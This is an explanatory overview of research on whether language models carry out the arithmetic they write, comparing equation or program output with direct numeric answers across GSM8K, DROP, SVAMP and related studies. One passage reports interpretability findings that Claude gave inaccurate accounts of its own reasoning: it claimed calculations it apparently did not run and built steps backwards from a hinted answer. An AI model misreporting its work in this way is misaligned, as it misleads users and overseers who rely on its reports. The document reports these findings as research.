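# Do language models carry out the arithmetic they write down? Generating equations versus predicting final numbers

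## From a word problem to a number: the two steps and how each can fail

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a problem with a numerical answer, it can write an equation or a short program and leave the calculation to ordinary software, or it can write the answer itself. The same model is often much better at setting up a calculation than at giving its result, so it may write a correct equation with a wrong value beside it. Such errors raise the question of whether the model calculates these values at all or just produces numbers that look right.

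Suppose Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem as an example. Solving it takes two steps. The first, *formulation*, is turning the words into an expression, 12 × 50/60. This requires noticing that the pay is by the hour and the time is in minutes, and supplying the number 60, which isn't in the problem. The second, *execution*, is finding the value of the expression, 10, by any method, step by step or not.

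If Weng's wage were $4,716 an hour, the formulation would keep the same structure, 4,716 × 50/60, but most people would want a pencil to work out the value, 3,930. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) made this kind of change to a whole set of school problems, replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. They compared 25 pairs of worked solutions by Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and in 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical before and after the change. One pair concerns a 5% discount. For a bag marked $140, the model took 95% of the price and correctly wrote $133. For a bag marked $3,921,772.0722, it again took 95% but wrote $3,730,654.0682. The correct value is about $3,725,683, so the answer was wrong, though it had the right size and the right first two digits.

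Experimenters can test the two steps separately. Cheng and colleagues pose the Weng problem in four forms. In one, the model must give the number of dollars, and in another, only the expression. In a third, letters replace the numbers (x dollars an hour, y minutes), so the answer is x × y/60 and the model has nothing to calculate. In the fourth, the model is given the expression 12 × (50/60) and must find its value, so it has nothing to formulate.

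### How a model comes to write a number

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, or short runs of digits. For any stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each token that could follow. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. One run through all the network's layers is a *forward pass*, and it yields one token. If a model has to answer the Weng question with no working, it has to do both the formulation and the execution before it writes "10", possibly within a single forward pass.

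Developers have two common ways of getting answers in a particular form. *Fine-tuning* trains the network further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. *Prompting with examples* leaves the parameters unchanged and places a few solved problems before the new one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that large models given eight solved problems with intermediate steps wrote steps of their own, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Each step becomes part of the text that later forward passes take in, so a long calculation can be spread over many passes.

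Three datasets recur in this research. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps each. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) introduced SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simpler problems that slightly vary existing ones. For instance, a problem might ask how many pens Mary has after Jack gives her three, where the original asked about Jack. *DROP* (2019) contains about 96,000 questions about paragraphs of text, and answering them requires operations such as adding, counting or sorting.

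### Three ways to arrange the work

In the simplest arrangement, the model reads the question and writes a *direct answer*, "10". Training it to do this requires only problems and their answers, while training a model to write equations also requires someone to supply an equation for every problem. In *Towards Tractable Mathematical Reasoning*, Faldu, Sheth and colleagues (2021) weigh this extra work against the advantage that people can inspect an equation.

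With *equation output*, the model writes 12 × 50/60 and software evaluates it. Gao and colleagues prompted Codex to write short Python programs with variable names that match the things in the problem, and they left the final answers out of their examples. An *interpreter*, software that runs a program exactly as written, including any mistakes, then produced the number.

In the remaining arrangement, the model writes a chain of thought and evaluates its own expressions. It might write that 50 minutes is 50/60 of an hour and that 12 × 50/60 = 10. This looks like equation output, but the model predicts the characters after the equals sign the same way it predicts all the others, and nothing checks them.

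Some systems mix these. Cobbe and colleagues found that their models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, often got calculations wrong, so they marked the calculations in the training solutions with double angle brackets. At test time, whenever the model wrote a well-formed calculation inside such brackets, Python computed the result and put it after the equals sign in place of the model's own answer, so the finished solution reads as though the model did the arithmetic. In the same paper, a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out solutions and 5.2% when it had to answer directly. Because Python did calculations in the written solutions, the difference is not due to the writing alone.

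A grader can score a model in two ways. *Equation-calculated accuracy* is the share of problems solved when software evaluates the model's equations, and *model-calculated accuracy* is the share for which the model's own final number is correct. The gap can be large. On GSM8K, Gao and colleagues measured 72.0% when Python ran the programs Codex wrote and 23.2% when Codex generated the programs' results without running them.

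### Where the errors fall

Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In one problem, Dan plants 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns on each rose. The model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, which is the right equation, but the answer should be 600. In another, Jill coaches 15 hours a week for 50 weeks at $30 an hour, and the model calculated her hours as 15 × 30 = 450. The multiplication is correct, but the model used her hourly rate instead of the number of weeks, so a calculator would not have fixed the error.

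Calculation errors were the only fault in 8% of the 50 solutions, and another 34% had them alongside other mistakes. More than half of the solutions needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the situation in the problem. These proportions describe one model from 2022. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that execution, rather than formulation, held down the scores of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models when they answered GSM8K questions without written steps.

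A solver can also produce a correct equation for poor reasons. Patel and colleagues built a solver that had no information about word order and found that it usually relied on a single word. For a problem in which John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, it relied on "every" and correctly produced 3 × 8. When the problem instead said that he delivered 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, it incorrectly produced 3 × 24.

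Wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right number, too. One problem was to find how many of 36 sunbathing penguins are left after one third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct answers and reported two such coincidences in their main text but one in their appendix.

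A short formula keeps these cases apart. Let F be the share of problems for which the model has the correct equation, E the share of those equations that it evaluates correctly, and L the share of wrong equations that still come with the right number. Every problem has either a correct equation or a wrong one, so the share of right final answers is

A = F·E + (1 − F)·L

If F = 0.8, E = 0.5 and L = 0.05, a model given 1,000 problems formulates 800 correctly and gets the right value for 400 of them. It formulates the other 200 wrongly but still gets the right answer for 10. The total is 410 right answers, so A = 0.41. About 2% of the right answers are lucky, close to the one or two in 50 that Wei and colleagues found.

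A perfect calculator would raise the model's score from 0.41 to 0.81, while perfect formulation with the same poor arithmetic would raise it only to 0.50. Most of its errors therefore come from arithmetic, not from misunderstanding the problems. A second model with F = 0.41, flawless arithmetic and no luck would also score 0.41, but a calculator would not help it. Final answers alone cannot distinguish the two models. The test format also affects the score, since blind guessing among five answer choices would put L near 0.2.

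E covers only the problems that the model formulates correctly, and these may be the easier ones. A wrong equation can also give the right answer by luck. LaMDA was prompted to write only an equation before its answer to a problem in which Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. It wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points, but software would have evaluated it to 9, which is the correct total.

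Direct answers are harder to study because there is no equation to grade. A researcher has to ask for the equation separately and assume that the model relies on something like it when it answers directly. Cheng and colleagues tested this substantial assumption by looking inside the networks.

### What "executes the arithmetic" can mean

When Python evaluates 12 × 50/60, the result is reliably right, a definite algorithm produces it, and it comes from the written expression. A language model's result may have only some of these properties.

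*Reliable output* means the model gives the right value across some stated range of numbers. This is a claim about behaviour, so a large enough table of memorised sums would satisfy it. Researchers can check this by testing the model on many calculations it is unlikely to have seen.

*An algorithmic process* means that the network calculates the value by a procedure that would also work for other numbers, though not necessarily the one children learn. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another fixing its last digit, which together give 95. They had also considered a memorised table and the school method as possible explanations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying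 the 1.

*Dependence on the written equation* means that the equation a model writes causes the number that follows it. This is a case of *faithfulness*, the degree to which the written steps produce the final answer. One test is to change the written 12 × 50/60 to 12 × 40/60 and see whether the answer changes from 10 to 8. Anthropic reports a case where dependence seems to fail. Given a hard problem that involved the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it inside the network. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. The researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what the network computes, so they could have missed a calculation, but the backward reasoning is positive evidence that the written steps did not produce the answer.

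None of these properties guarantees the others. A model could depend entirely on its written equation but still evaluate it incorrectly, as LaMDA may have done with the thorns.

### Does predicting tokens rule out calculating?

A language model that predicts the next token may still be calculating, because one good way to predict what follows "36 + 59 =" is to add. The common objection that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot be calculating, overlooks this. "Predicts tokens" describes the network's input and output, not how it arrives at the prediction.

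A model that predicts the next token can learn to do arithmetic reliably. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even very simple next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if their training text spells out the intermediate steps. He also trained a fairly basic network, without the attention layers that modern language models use, to multiply two four-digit numbers by writing out the working. It performed about as well as a language model nine times its size.

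Token prediction can also follow an algorithm exactly. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used 1,857 string-rewriting rules that can run any computer program when applied repeatedly. They found a prompt under which Meta's Llama 4 applies every rule correctly. With a simple outer loop to feed it the right stretch of text, and unlimited room to write, the model can therefore carry out any algorithm. A model's answer can also depend on the equation it has written, because the model computes each new token from the text so far.

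These results show what is possible, but they don't show what a model does when somebody asks about Weng's pay. Lewandowski and colleagues extend their proof to networks with random, untrained weights, given a suitable encoding of the symbols, and nobody would expect those networks to solve a word problem. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the related point that a predictor's ability to express a computation is little evidence that it can learn that computation efficiently from data.

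Predicting a final number directly may also fail because its first digit can depend on later steps. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a planning task in which the first token of the answer depends on a path that the model would have to work out in reverse, and next-token training fails to teach the task. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out a similar problem in addition, since models write numbers from left to right while the standard method works from right to left. In 4,567 + 5,433, the first digit of the sum depends on the carry from 7 + 3. A model that answers directly must account for that carry before it writes anything, whereas one that writes out its steps can start from the units.

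## Training a model to write an equation and training it to write the answer

What developers train a model to write partly determines how much it must work out before it writes the first digit. Current general-purpose models can produce an equation, a program or a bare number on request. From about 2017 to 2022, researchers mostly trained smaller networks specifically for numerical problems, and each network learned one kind of output. Some wrote expressions for software to evaluate, and others wrote the digits of the answer.

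### Word problems as translation

*Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022) traces programs that turn word problems into equations back to STUDENT, from 1964. STUDENT and its successors matched sentences to handwritten patterns, such as "[owner] has [number] [objects]", that were paired with equations. They handled irrelevant details well but failed on wording that nobody had anticipated. From 2014, statistical solvers chose among equation templates collected from training problems, so they couldn't solve problems that needed a new template.

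In 2017 researchers began to treat the task as translation from words into an equation. They used *sequence-to-sequence* networks, in which an encoder turns the problem into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder writes the output one symbol at a time.

In *Semantically-Aligned Equation Generation for Solving and Reasoning Math Word Problems*, Chiang and Chen (2018) built a decoder that assembles the equation on a stack, a list it can add to or remove from only at the top. In one of their examples, Tom has $10, buys 5 pens at $1 each, and spends the rest on notebooks at $0.50 each. The equation is x = (10 − 1 × 5) ÷ 0.5. The decoder pushes 10, 1 and 5 onto the stack and applies ×, which replaces the top two items with 1 × 5. Applying − leaves 10 − 1 × 5. The decoder then pushes 0.5 and applies ÷. Each number has a vector that reflects the words around it, which helps the network tell a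 price from a quantity. The network computes a new vector for 1 × 5 but doesn't have to find its value. SymPy, a Python package for algebra, solves the finished equation.

Chiang and Chen needed an equation for every problem to train this network. At each step, training raises the probability of the action needed to build the annotated equation, and none of those actions is a calculation. The decoder also blocks impossible actions, such as applying × when the stack holds only one item, so every output is a valid expression, though it may be the wrong one.

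Their network solved 65.8% of the problems in Math23K, a set of 23,162 Chinese word problems with equations. A plain sequence-to-sequence network from 2017 had solved 58.1%. A much simpler method, which reused the equation template of the most similar training problem, solved 47.2%. Nearly half of the problems therefore required little more than recognising a familiar type.

### BERT with a calculator

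Reading-comprehension datasets such as DROP supply answers but no equations. In *Giving BERT a Calculator*, Andor, He and colleagues (2019) trained a model on these answers while still leaving the arithmetic to software. They started from BERT, a Google language model that gives each token in a passage a vector reflecting its context and does not write text. They added a set of small programs that could add or subtract two numbers from the passage, add three, subtract a number from 100, or copy out a piece of text. The model scored the possible programs and ran the one with the highest score.

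One passage mentions 55,893 Chinese nationals and 48,341 people from Europe living in Bangkok, and the question is how many more Chinese than European nationals there are. The model chose Diff(55893, 48341), and the calculator returned 7,552. NAQANet, the system introduced with DROP, labels each number in the passage separately as plus, minus or unused. It labeled 55,893 as minus and no number as plus, so its answer was −55,893.

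The scoring works as follows. Let h_i and h_j be BERT's vectors for two numbers in the passage. A small network combines these two vectors, along with their element-by-element product, into one vector h_d for the pair. Each operation has a learned vector of its own, w_op, and the score of program d is

ρ(d) = w_op · h_d

Sum and Diff applied to the same two numbers therefore share h_d and differ only in w_op. The model turns the scores into probabilities by comparing each program with all its competitors:

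P(d) = exp ρ(d) / Σ exp ρ(d′)

A passage with 100 numbers has too many three-number sums to score them all, so the model scores only those that extend one of its 128 best two-number sums.

This system gave exactly the right answer to 77.0% of DROP's test questions, against 44.2% for NAQANet. The comparison overstates the calculator's value, because NAQANet did not use BERT. A cleaner test is to add one operation and change nothing else. On DROP's development questions, a separate set that researchers use while building a system, the model scored 66.5% with only the simplest programs and 75.5% once it could also subtract from 100. The simplest programs could not answer questions like "what percentage of the population does not live in Bangkok?", and DROP has many of these.

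The model learned new operations easily because it only had to learn when to use them, while the calculator carried them out. Andor and colleagues also tried 562 one-step word problems, about half of which require multiplication or division. Adding those two operations raised the share of problems the model solved from 48.6% to 74.0%, after training on only about 450 problems at a time.

### Programs that are right by accident

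Since DROP does not say which program leads to an answer, Andor and colleagues had a computer search for every program on the menu that produced the known answer. They then trained the model to raise the total probability of all of them, by minimising

loss = −log Σ P(d), summed over the programs that reach the answer

Among the answers for which the search found a program, 36% had two or more. Suppose a football report mentions field goals of 20, 30 and 50 yards, and the question is how much longer the 50-yard goal was than the 30-yard one. Diff(50, 30) correctly gives 20. Copying "20" from the passage gives the same answer only by coincidence, but both programs count equally in the loss.

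Say the model gives Diff(50, 30) a probability of 0.1 and copying a probability of 0.3, for a total of 0.4. Differentiating the loss shows that a training step pushes up the score of a program with probability P(d) by P(d)/0.4 − P(d), which is 0.15 for the subtraction and 0.45 for the copying. The accidental program gets three times the push because the model already gave it three times the probability.

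Other questions can correct this. If the goals in another report are 20, 30 and 55 yards, the answer to the same kind of question is 25, and copying no longer works. Andor and colleagues tracked the probabilities the model gave to different programs on the ambiguous questions. At first it spread its probability over about six programs per question, and after four passes through the data it typically gave 95–99% to one. That program could still be the wrong one, but accidental programs tend to fail on new passages, so a score of 77.0% on unseen questions suggests that most of the choices were sound.

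Saha, Joty and Hoi (2021) faced a harder version of this problem in *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning*. Their model picks an operation and some numbers, and its only feedback is +1 if the result matches the answer and −1 if it does not. A DROP question offers about 12,000 such choices on average, so the model rarely picks one that gives the right answer, and some of those that do are right by accident. To get training started, they reinforced whichever answer-reaching choice the model already gave the highest probability, which could entrench that choice even if it was correct only by chance.

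Written solutions are open to the same kind of error. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a *verifier*, to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem and labelled each by its final answer alone, so the verifier learned from some solutions labelled correct despite flawed reasoning.

### A calculator in the middle of a solution

Andor and colleagues' model chooses a single program, but a GSM8K solution has calculations throughout the text, and later steps depend on earlier results. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ran their calculator while the model was writing. In one training solution, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies, and the text reads `4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8 dozen cookies`.

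Cobbe and colleagues added the brackets to the human-written solutions using hand-coded rules and a fine-tuned model. This method rarely marked anything incorrectly but often skipped calculations it could have marked. During training, the brackets and their contents are ordinary text. The model learns to predict the 8 after `4*2=` the same way it learns to predict "dozen", so it gets some practice at arithmetic. During testing, Python replaces the model's prediction with the calculated value, and the model continues as if it had predicted that value. If the evaluation fails or takes too long, the model's own prediction stays in place.

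The calculator can help only if the model gives it the right expression to evaluate. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters correctly reached 5x = 100, but then wrote `x=<<25=25>>25` when it should have put 100/5 in the brackets. Python evaluated 25 as 25, and the model gave Jeff $100 instead of $80. The same limit applies to later systems in which models choose when to use a calculator, and to the method that Chen, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022), in which large models are prompted to write programs.

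### Learning to write the answer

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) tested how well a network could answer maths questions with no calculator and no written working. They generated 2 million training questions for each of many school topics, from addition to calculus. The network read each question and wrote its answer one character at a time, and an answer counted only if every character was right. They designed the test so that at most about 2% of its questions could have appeared in training, which limited how much memorisation could help.

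Their best network was a small, 30-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It correctly answered 76% of new questions that were like its training questions, and 50% of questions that went beyond them, for example by using larger numbers or more of them.

The model scored 90% or more on questions that only added and subtracted several numbers, or only multiplied and divided them, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four operations and included brackets. The answers were equally large in each case, so their size cannot explain the drop. Saxton and colleagues suggested that a network can process a long sum all at once, but must work out 1 + 3 before it can work out 8/(1 + 3). They concluded that the networks had mostly learned "relatively shallow tricks" instead of procedures for manipulating values.

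Some of the errors support this reading. The networks could correctly add six or fewer 1s but gave 6 for the sum of seven 1s, although they could add seven varied numbers, some of them in the hundreds. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation, but guessed that the networks add numbers in groups and lose track of the groups when all the numbers look the same. One transformer answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was missing. Asked for the prime factors of 235,232,673, a transformer gave 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1,487. This looks like a factorisation, but only 3, 13 and 19 are correct, and the remaining factor is 317,453.

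In tests on harder questions, the networks did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than they had seen in training, but failed completely when a question had more numbers to add than any in training. A network that kept a running total could have handled the extra numbers.

Some of the networks in the study were recurrent, meaning that they process their input one step at a time. One type did better when Saxton and colleagues let it compute for up to 16 blank steps between reading the question and writing the first character of the answer.

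### GenBERT and its arithmetic practice

DROP is much smaller than Saxton and colleagues' dataset, so a model trained to write answers from DROP alone gets little practice at arithmetic. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) added practice material to make up for this. Their model, GenBERT, is a version of BERT with a decoder that writes numbers digit by digit. When trained on DROP alone, it answered 46.1% of the development questions exactly right.

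They then trained a fresh copy on synthetic examples before training it on DROP. One million of these were bare exercises, such as sums of up to four numbers, maximums, differences between dates, and percentages. Another 2.5 million were questions about computer-generated stories. In one story, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families, and the model must answer that there are 47 more Japanese families. GenBERT correctly answered over 96% of new examples of both kinds, and its DROP score rose to 68.8%.

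This depended on how the exercises were fed into the network. BERT normally splits numbers into irregular chunks, and the model failed to learn the exercises at all that way, so Geva and colleagues split every number into single digits. They also randomly shifted the position labels, because the exercises were so short that they worried the model would learn to calculate only at the start of a text. Without the shift, the DROP score of one version fell from 63.8% to 61.5%.

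Geva and colleagues chose not to use a calculator because some questions require arithmetic but have text as their answer. To find how many yards Phil Dawson threw for touchdowns, a model can pick out the numbers and let software add them. To find who threw 45 yards in total, it has to work out the sums for different players and then return a name, so it has no final expression to pass to a calculator. GenBERT did slightly better on questions with text answers than a comparable system with built-in addition and subtraction, and Geva and colleagues think this may be because GenBERT does such calculations internally.

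However, the practice material resembled the test. Geva and colleagues chose the exercises with DROP in mind and included subtracting a percentage from 100, the operation that had gained Andor and colleagues nine points. The sentence patterns in the stories came from a collection of word problems by the same researchers who made AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems. Geva and colleagues tested GenBERT on AddSub without further training, and practice raised its score from 2% to 22.8%. The shared sentence patterns probably contributed little to this gain, since the bare exercises alone also gave 22.8% and the stories alone gave 10.4%. But 22.8% is still a poor score on simple problems. On AddSub and two similar sets, GenBERT solved no problems whose calculation involved more than three numbers, and the systems with built-in arithmetic failed on these too.

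Saha and colleagues object that the synthetic data gave GenBERT explicit training in arithmetic that models trained only on DROP's answers do not get. Without that data, GenBERT answered 42.3% of DROP's numerical questions, against 51.0% for their own model, which picks an operation for software to carry out. This is a fair comparison of what the two designs learn from answers alone, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of GenBERT, since a computer can generate arithmetic exercises with very little effort.

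A more serious problem is that GenBERT's skills extended little beyond its exercises. Geva and colleagues examined 100 of its errors on DROP. In 43 of them, the question needed a skill the exercises did not cover, such as sorting, or was not numerical at all. Another 23 were near misses, including numbers with only some digits right.

### Practising on the results of programs

Pi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning Like Program Executors*, trained models to predict what a program would return. In the arithmetic version, the model might see the expression x + y − z and a list of up to 30 variables, including x = 152.0, y = 99.0 and z = 70.3, and have to write 180.7. It had to find the relevant numbers before combining them, much as it would when answering a question about a passage. Pi and colleagues generated 4 million such examples, using only addition and subtraction and values up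 to 1,000. They trained BART-Large, a language model that generates text, on these examples before fine-tuning it on DROP.

| System | What it writes for a calculated answer | Arithmetic practice before DROP | Exact answers on DROP development questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | plus or minus signs for the numbers | none | 46.8% |
| BERT with a calculator (Andor and colleagues) | a small program | none | 77.0% |
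| GenBERT (Geva and colleagues) | the digits | none | 46.1% |
| GenBERT | the digits | 3.5 million examples | 68.8% |
| BART-Large (Pi and colleagues) | the digits | none | 66.2% |
| BART-Large | the digits | 4 million examples | 75.2% |

The table doesn't cleanly compare writing equations with writing answers, because the underlying models differ. GenBERT uses a smaller version of BERT than Andor and colleagues did. Without practice, BART-Large scored 20 points higher than GenBERT, nearly as much as GenBERT gained from its 3.5 million practice examples. With practice, BART-Large came within two points of the system with a calculator. DROP's calculations are short, though, and seldom involve more than three numbers.

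Pi and colleagues also tried a broader set of programs, written in SQL, a language for querying databases. This raised the DROP score to 77.7%. On the addition and subtraction problems in SVAMP, which the model had not trained on, the score rose from 12.4% to 33.5%.

To find out what the model was learning from, Pi and colleagues trained another copy to fill in missing parts of the SQL queries without predicting any results. This hardly changed its DROP score, so the model had to practise producing the programs' results, not just see the programs. Replacing the SQL keywords with rare, unrelated words lowered the score only from 77.7% to 76.9%, which suggests that the benefit did not come from familiar vocabulary. When they removed every program containing arithmetic, the model did poorly on DROP. The skills a model practises have to overlap with those the test requires, as they did for GenBERT.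 Pi and colleagues say they do not know how the skills transfer from programs to ordinary text.

### Correct equations from surface cues

When software evaluates a model's equation, every wrong answer comes from a mistake in formulating the problem, but a right answer is weaker evidence that the model formulated it well. Patel and colleagues showed this in 2021 by testing three equation solvers on problems with the question deleted, leaving only the story. On MAWPS, a standard collection of 2,373 problems, the best solver still answered 77.7% correctly, down from 88.7% with the question included. On ASDiv-A, a more varied collection, the best score fell from 82.2% to 64.4%.

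The solver with no information about word order relied on words such as "every" and scored 77.9% on MAWPS. It correctly wrote 10 − 6 for a problem about a box of 10 apples, with 6 red and the rest green. When Patel and colleagues reworded the problem to say that each apple is either red or green, it wrote 10 / 6. They claim only that a high score on these collections does not rule out that the full solvers worked this way.

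SVAMP was created to address this problem. Like those in ASDiv-A, its problems need no more than two operations, but many of them change the question or add an irrelevant number. The best solver's score dropped to 43.8%, and the solver without word order scored 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% from always using the most common equation template. The best solver was right on 78.3% of problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three. When there are only two numbers, the solver mainly has to choose an operation, and a single word often indicates which one. A third number forces it to work out what each number refers to.

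### What the training costs and where it breaks down

The designs differ in what people must provide. Chiang and Chen needed an equation for each of thousands of problems, and Cobbe and colleagues paid people to write full solutions. Andor and colleagues needed only answers, but the search for matching programs takes more computation with each operation added, because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with their length. A model trained to write answers directly needs no equations, written solutions or search, but it needs far more examples. Saxton and colleagues generated 2 million for each type of question, whereas about 450 problems were enough to teach Andor and colleagues' model when to multiply and divide.

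An equation solver also has trouble when a problem requires a number that isn't in the text, such as the 60 in Weng's problem. Chiang and Chen's decoder had only two outside numbers, 1 and π. The only one in the programs that Andor and colleagues used was the 100 in "100 minus a number". A calculator couldn't have made up for the missing numbers, but later models that write free-form equations or Python can write the 60 themselves.

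Unfamiliar number ranges mostly hurt models that do their own arithmetic. GenBERT's practice data used whole numbers up to 20,000, and Geva and colleagues proposed widening the range to fix some of its near misses. A solver that copies numbers into an expression does not calculate with them, so longer numbers need not make its task harder.

These systems are long out of date, but an experiment from November 2026 shows the same pattern in a much stronger model. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) fine-tuned three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on the same 1,353 GSM8K questions. One copy learned to write its working and answer in words, another to write Python, and the third to write programs in Lean, a language used mainly for checking proofs. On 500 new problems with six-digit numbers, the Python copy solved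 95.0% and the Lean copy 94.6%. The copy that did its own arithmetic solved only 38.4%, even though it wrote out its steps, which is easier than giving the answer directly.

In a larger experiment, Liu and Ran varied the length of the numbers while keeping the structure of the calculation the same. Each extra digit, from three to six, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points when it did its own arithmetic, but had essentially no effect when it wrote Lean. Extra operations did lower accuracy with Lean, because they make the expression harder to write. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 86.5% of two-operation problems with Lean but only 44.0% of those with four. Nearly all of its programs still ran, but more of them computed the wrong thing.

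Programs offer less of an advantage when the numbers are ordinary. On 300 SVAMP problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.0% with written steps and 88.0% with Lean. On 300 questions from Saxton and colleagues' dataset, it did better with written steps, scoring 85.7% compared with 80.7% with Lean. About 11% of the Lean programs for those questions failed to run, an error that cannot occur when the model writes the answer itself.

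## The same model compared on both outputs

A researcher has to keep the model the same to see what difference the output makes. *Solving Linear Algebra by Program Synthesis* (Drori and Verma, 2021) reported that Codex wrote programs that correctly answered all 60 questions taken from two university courses, while GPT-3 answered none correctly. But Codex and GPT-3 are different models, and Drori and Verma often reworded a question until Codex's program gave the right answer. Other experiments give one model the same questions and change only what it has to write.

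### One small model on many kinds of mathematics

Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022), in *Līla*, collected about 134,000 questions from 20 existing datasets and paired them with Python programs that produce the answers. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write both programs and direct answers. They scored the results with F1, a measure that gives partial credit when an answer shares only some words with the correct one. Averaged over 23 overlapping categories of question, the model scored 0.480 when Python ran its programs and 0.252 when it answered directly. Nine of the categories are types of mathematics:

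| Type of mathematics | Direct answer | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|
| Basic maths | 0.693 | 0.790 |
| Multiplication and division | 0.155 | 0.448 |
| Number theory | 0.129 | 0.358 |
| Algebra | 0.203 | 0.473 |
| Geometry | 0.297 | 0.079 |
| Statistics | 0.115 | 0.947 |
| Calculus | 0.102 | 0.495 |
| Linear algebra | 0.240 | 0.808 |
| Advanced maths | 0.019 | 0.160 |

Arithmetic explains only part of the biggest gains, which were in statistics and linear algebra. The model's programs could call ready-made functions for these problems, such as `np.linalg.det`, which computes the determinant of a matrix. When the model answers directly, it has to know how to compute the determinant and carry out the steps itself. The results for multiplication and division give a better idea of how much Python helps as a plain calculator.

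Geometry is the one type of mathematics in which direct answers did better. This is probably due to the particular questions, because on geometry questions from datasets that Mishra and colleagues had kept out of training, the programs scored 0.250 and the direct answers 0.105. In statistics, the programs' score fell from 0.947 to 0.164 on unfamiliar datasets, slightly below the 0.179 for direct answers. The model had apparently learned which function to call for certain kinds of question, which helped little with other kinds. But after further training on a fifth of the data from the unfamiliar datasets, its programs scored 67.1%, while its direct answers reached only 32.3% even with all of the data.

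Having the model write programs instead of direct answers helped most on questions with little language to interpret. The score rose from 0.140 to 0.703 on questions written purely in mathematical notation, but only from 0.215 to 0.288 on questions in complex language.

About 10% of the programs failed to run, and 86% of those failures were syntax errors. Often the model stopped before the program was complete, or started to do the calculation itself instead of leaving it to the interpreter, writing a line such as `2+3=5`, which is not valid Python.

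### Codex with and without Python

Gao and colleagues left Codex's parameters alone and changed only the solved examples in its prompt. These table entries are percentages of problems solved:

| Problems | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one operation) | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.6 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| MultiArith (several operations) | 44.0 | 95.9 | 99.2 |
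| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |

When a problem takes a single operation on small numbers, using Python barely improves accuracy. Codex's direct answers get much worse with more operations, but writing out the steps recovers most of the lost accuracy. On GSM8K, a chain of thought scores 46 points higher than a direct answer, and a program run by Python scores another 6 points higher.

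GSM-Hard alters GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a number of up to seven digits. Half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Codex scored 42 points lower on GSM-Hard than on GSM8K when it wrote a chain of thought, and 11 points lower when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues also put larger numbers into the worked examples in the prompt, in case Codex was copying a style suited to small ones, but this raised the chain-of-thought score by only half a point.

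Codex's reasoning hardly changed in 16 of the 25 pairs of solutions, which suggests that the arithmetic was the main problem, but Gao and colleagues used a loose standard for "identical". In one of those 16 pairs, Pete buys two boxes of 90 contact lenses at $100 a box, with 10% off, and Codex left out the discount. When the price was $5,451,440 a box, Codex applied the discount but included the price of only one box. It then calculated 4,906,296 / 180 as 2,725,849, which is about a hundred times too large.

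Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. Following the original reasoning gives −46,593,607, and Codex wrote −55,828,829. The arithmetic is wrong, but it's hard to say what a good answer would be.

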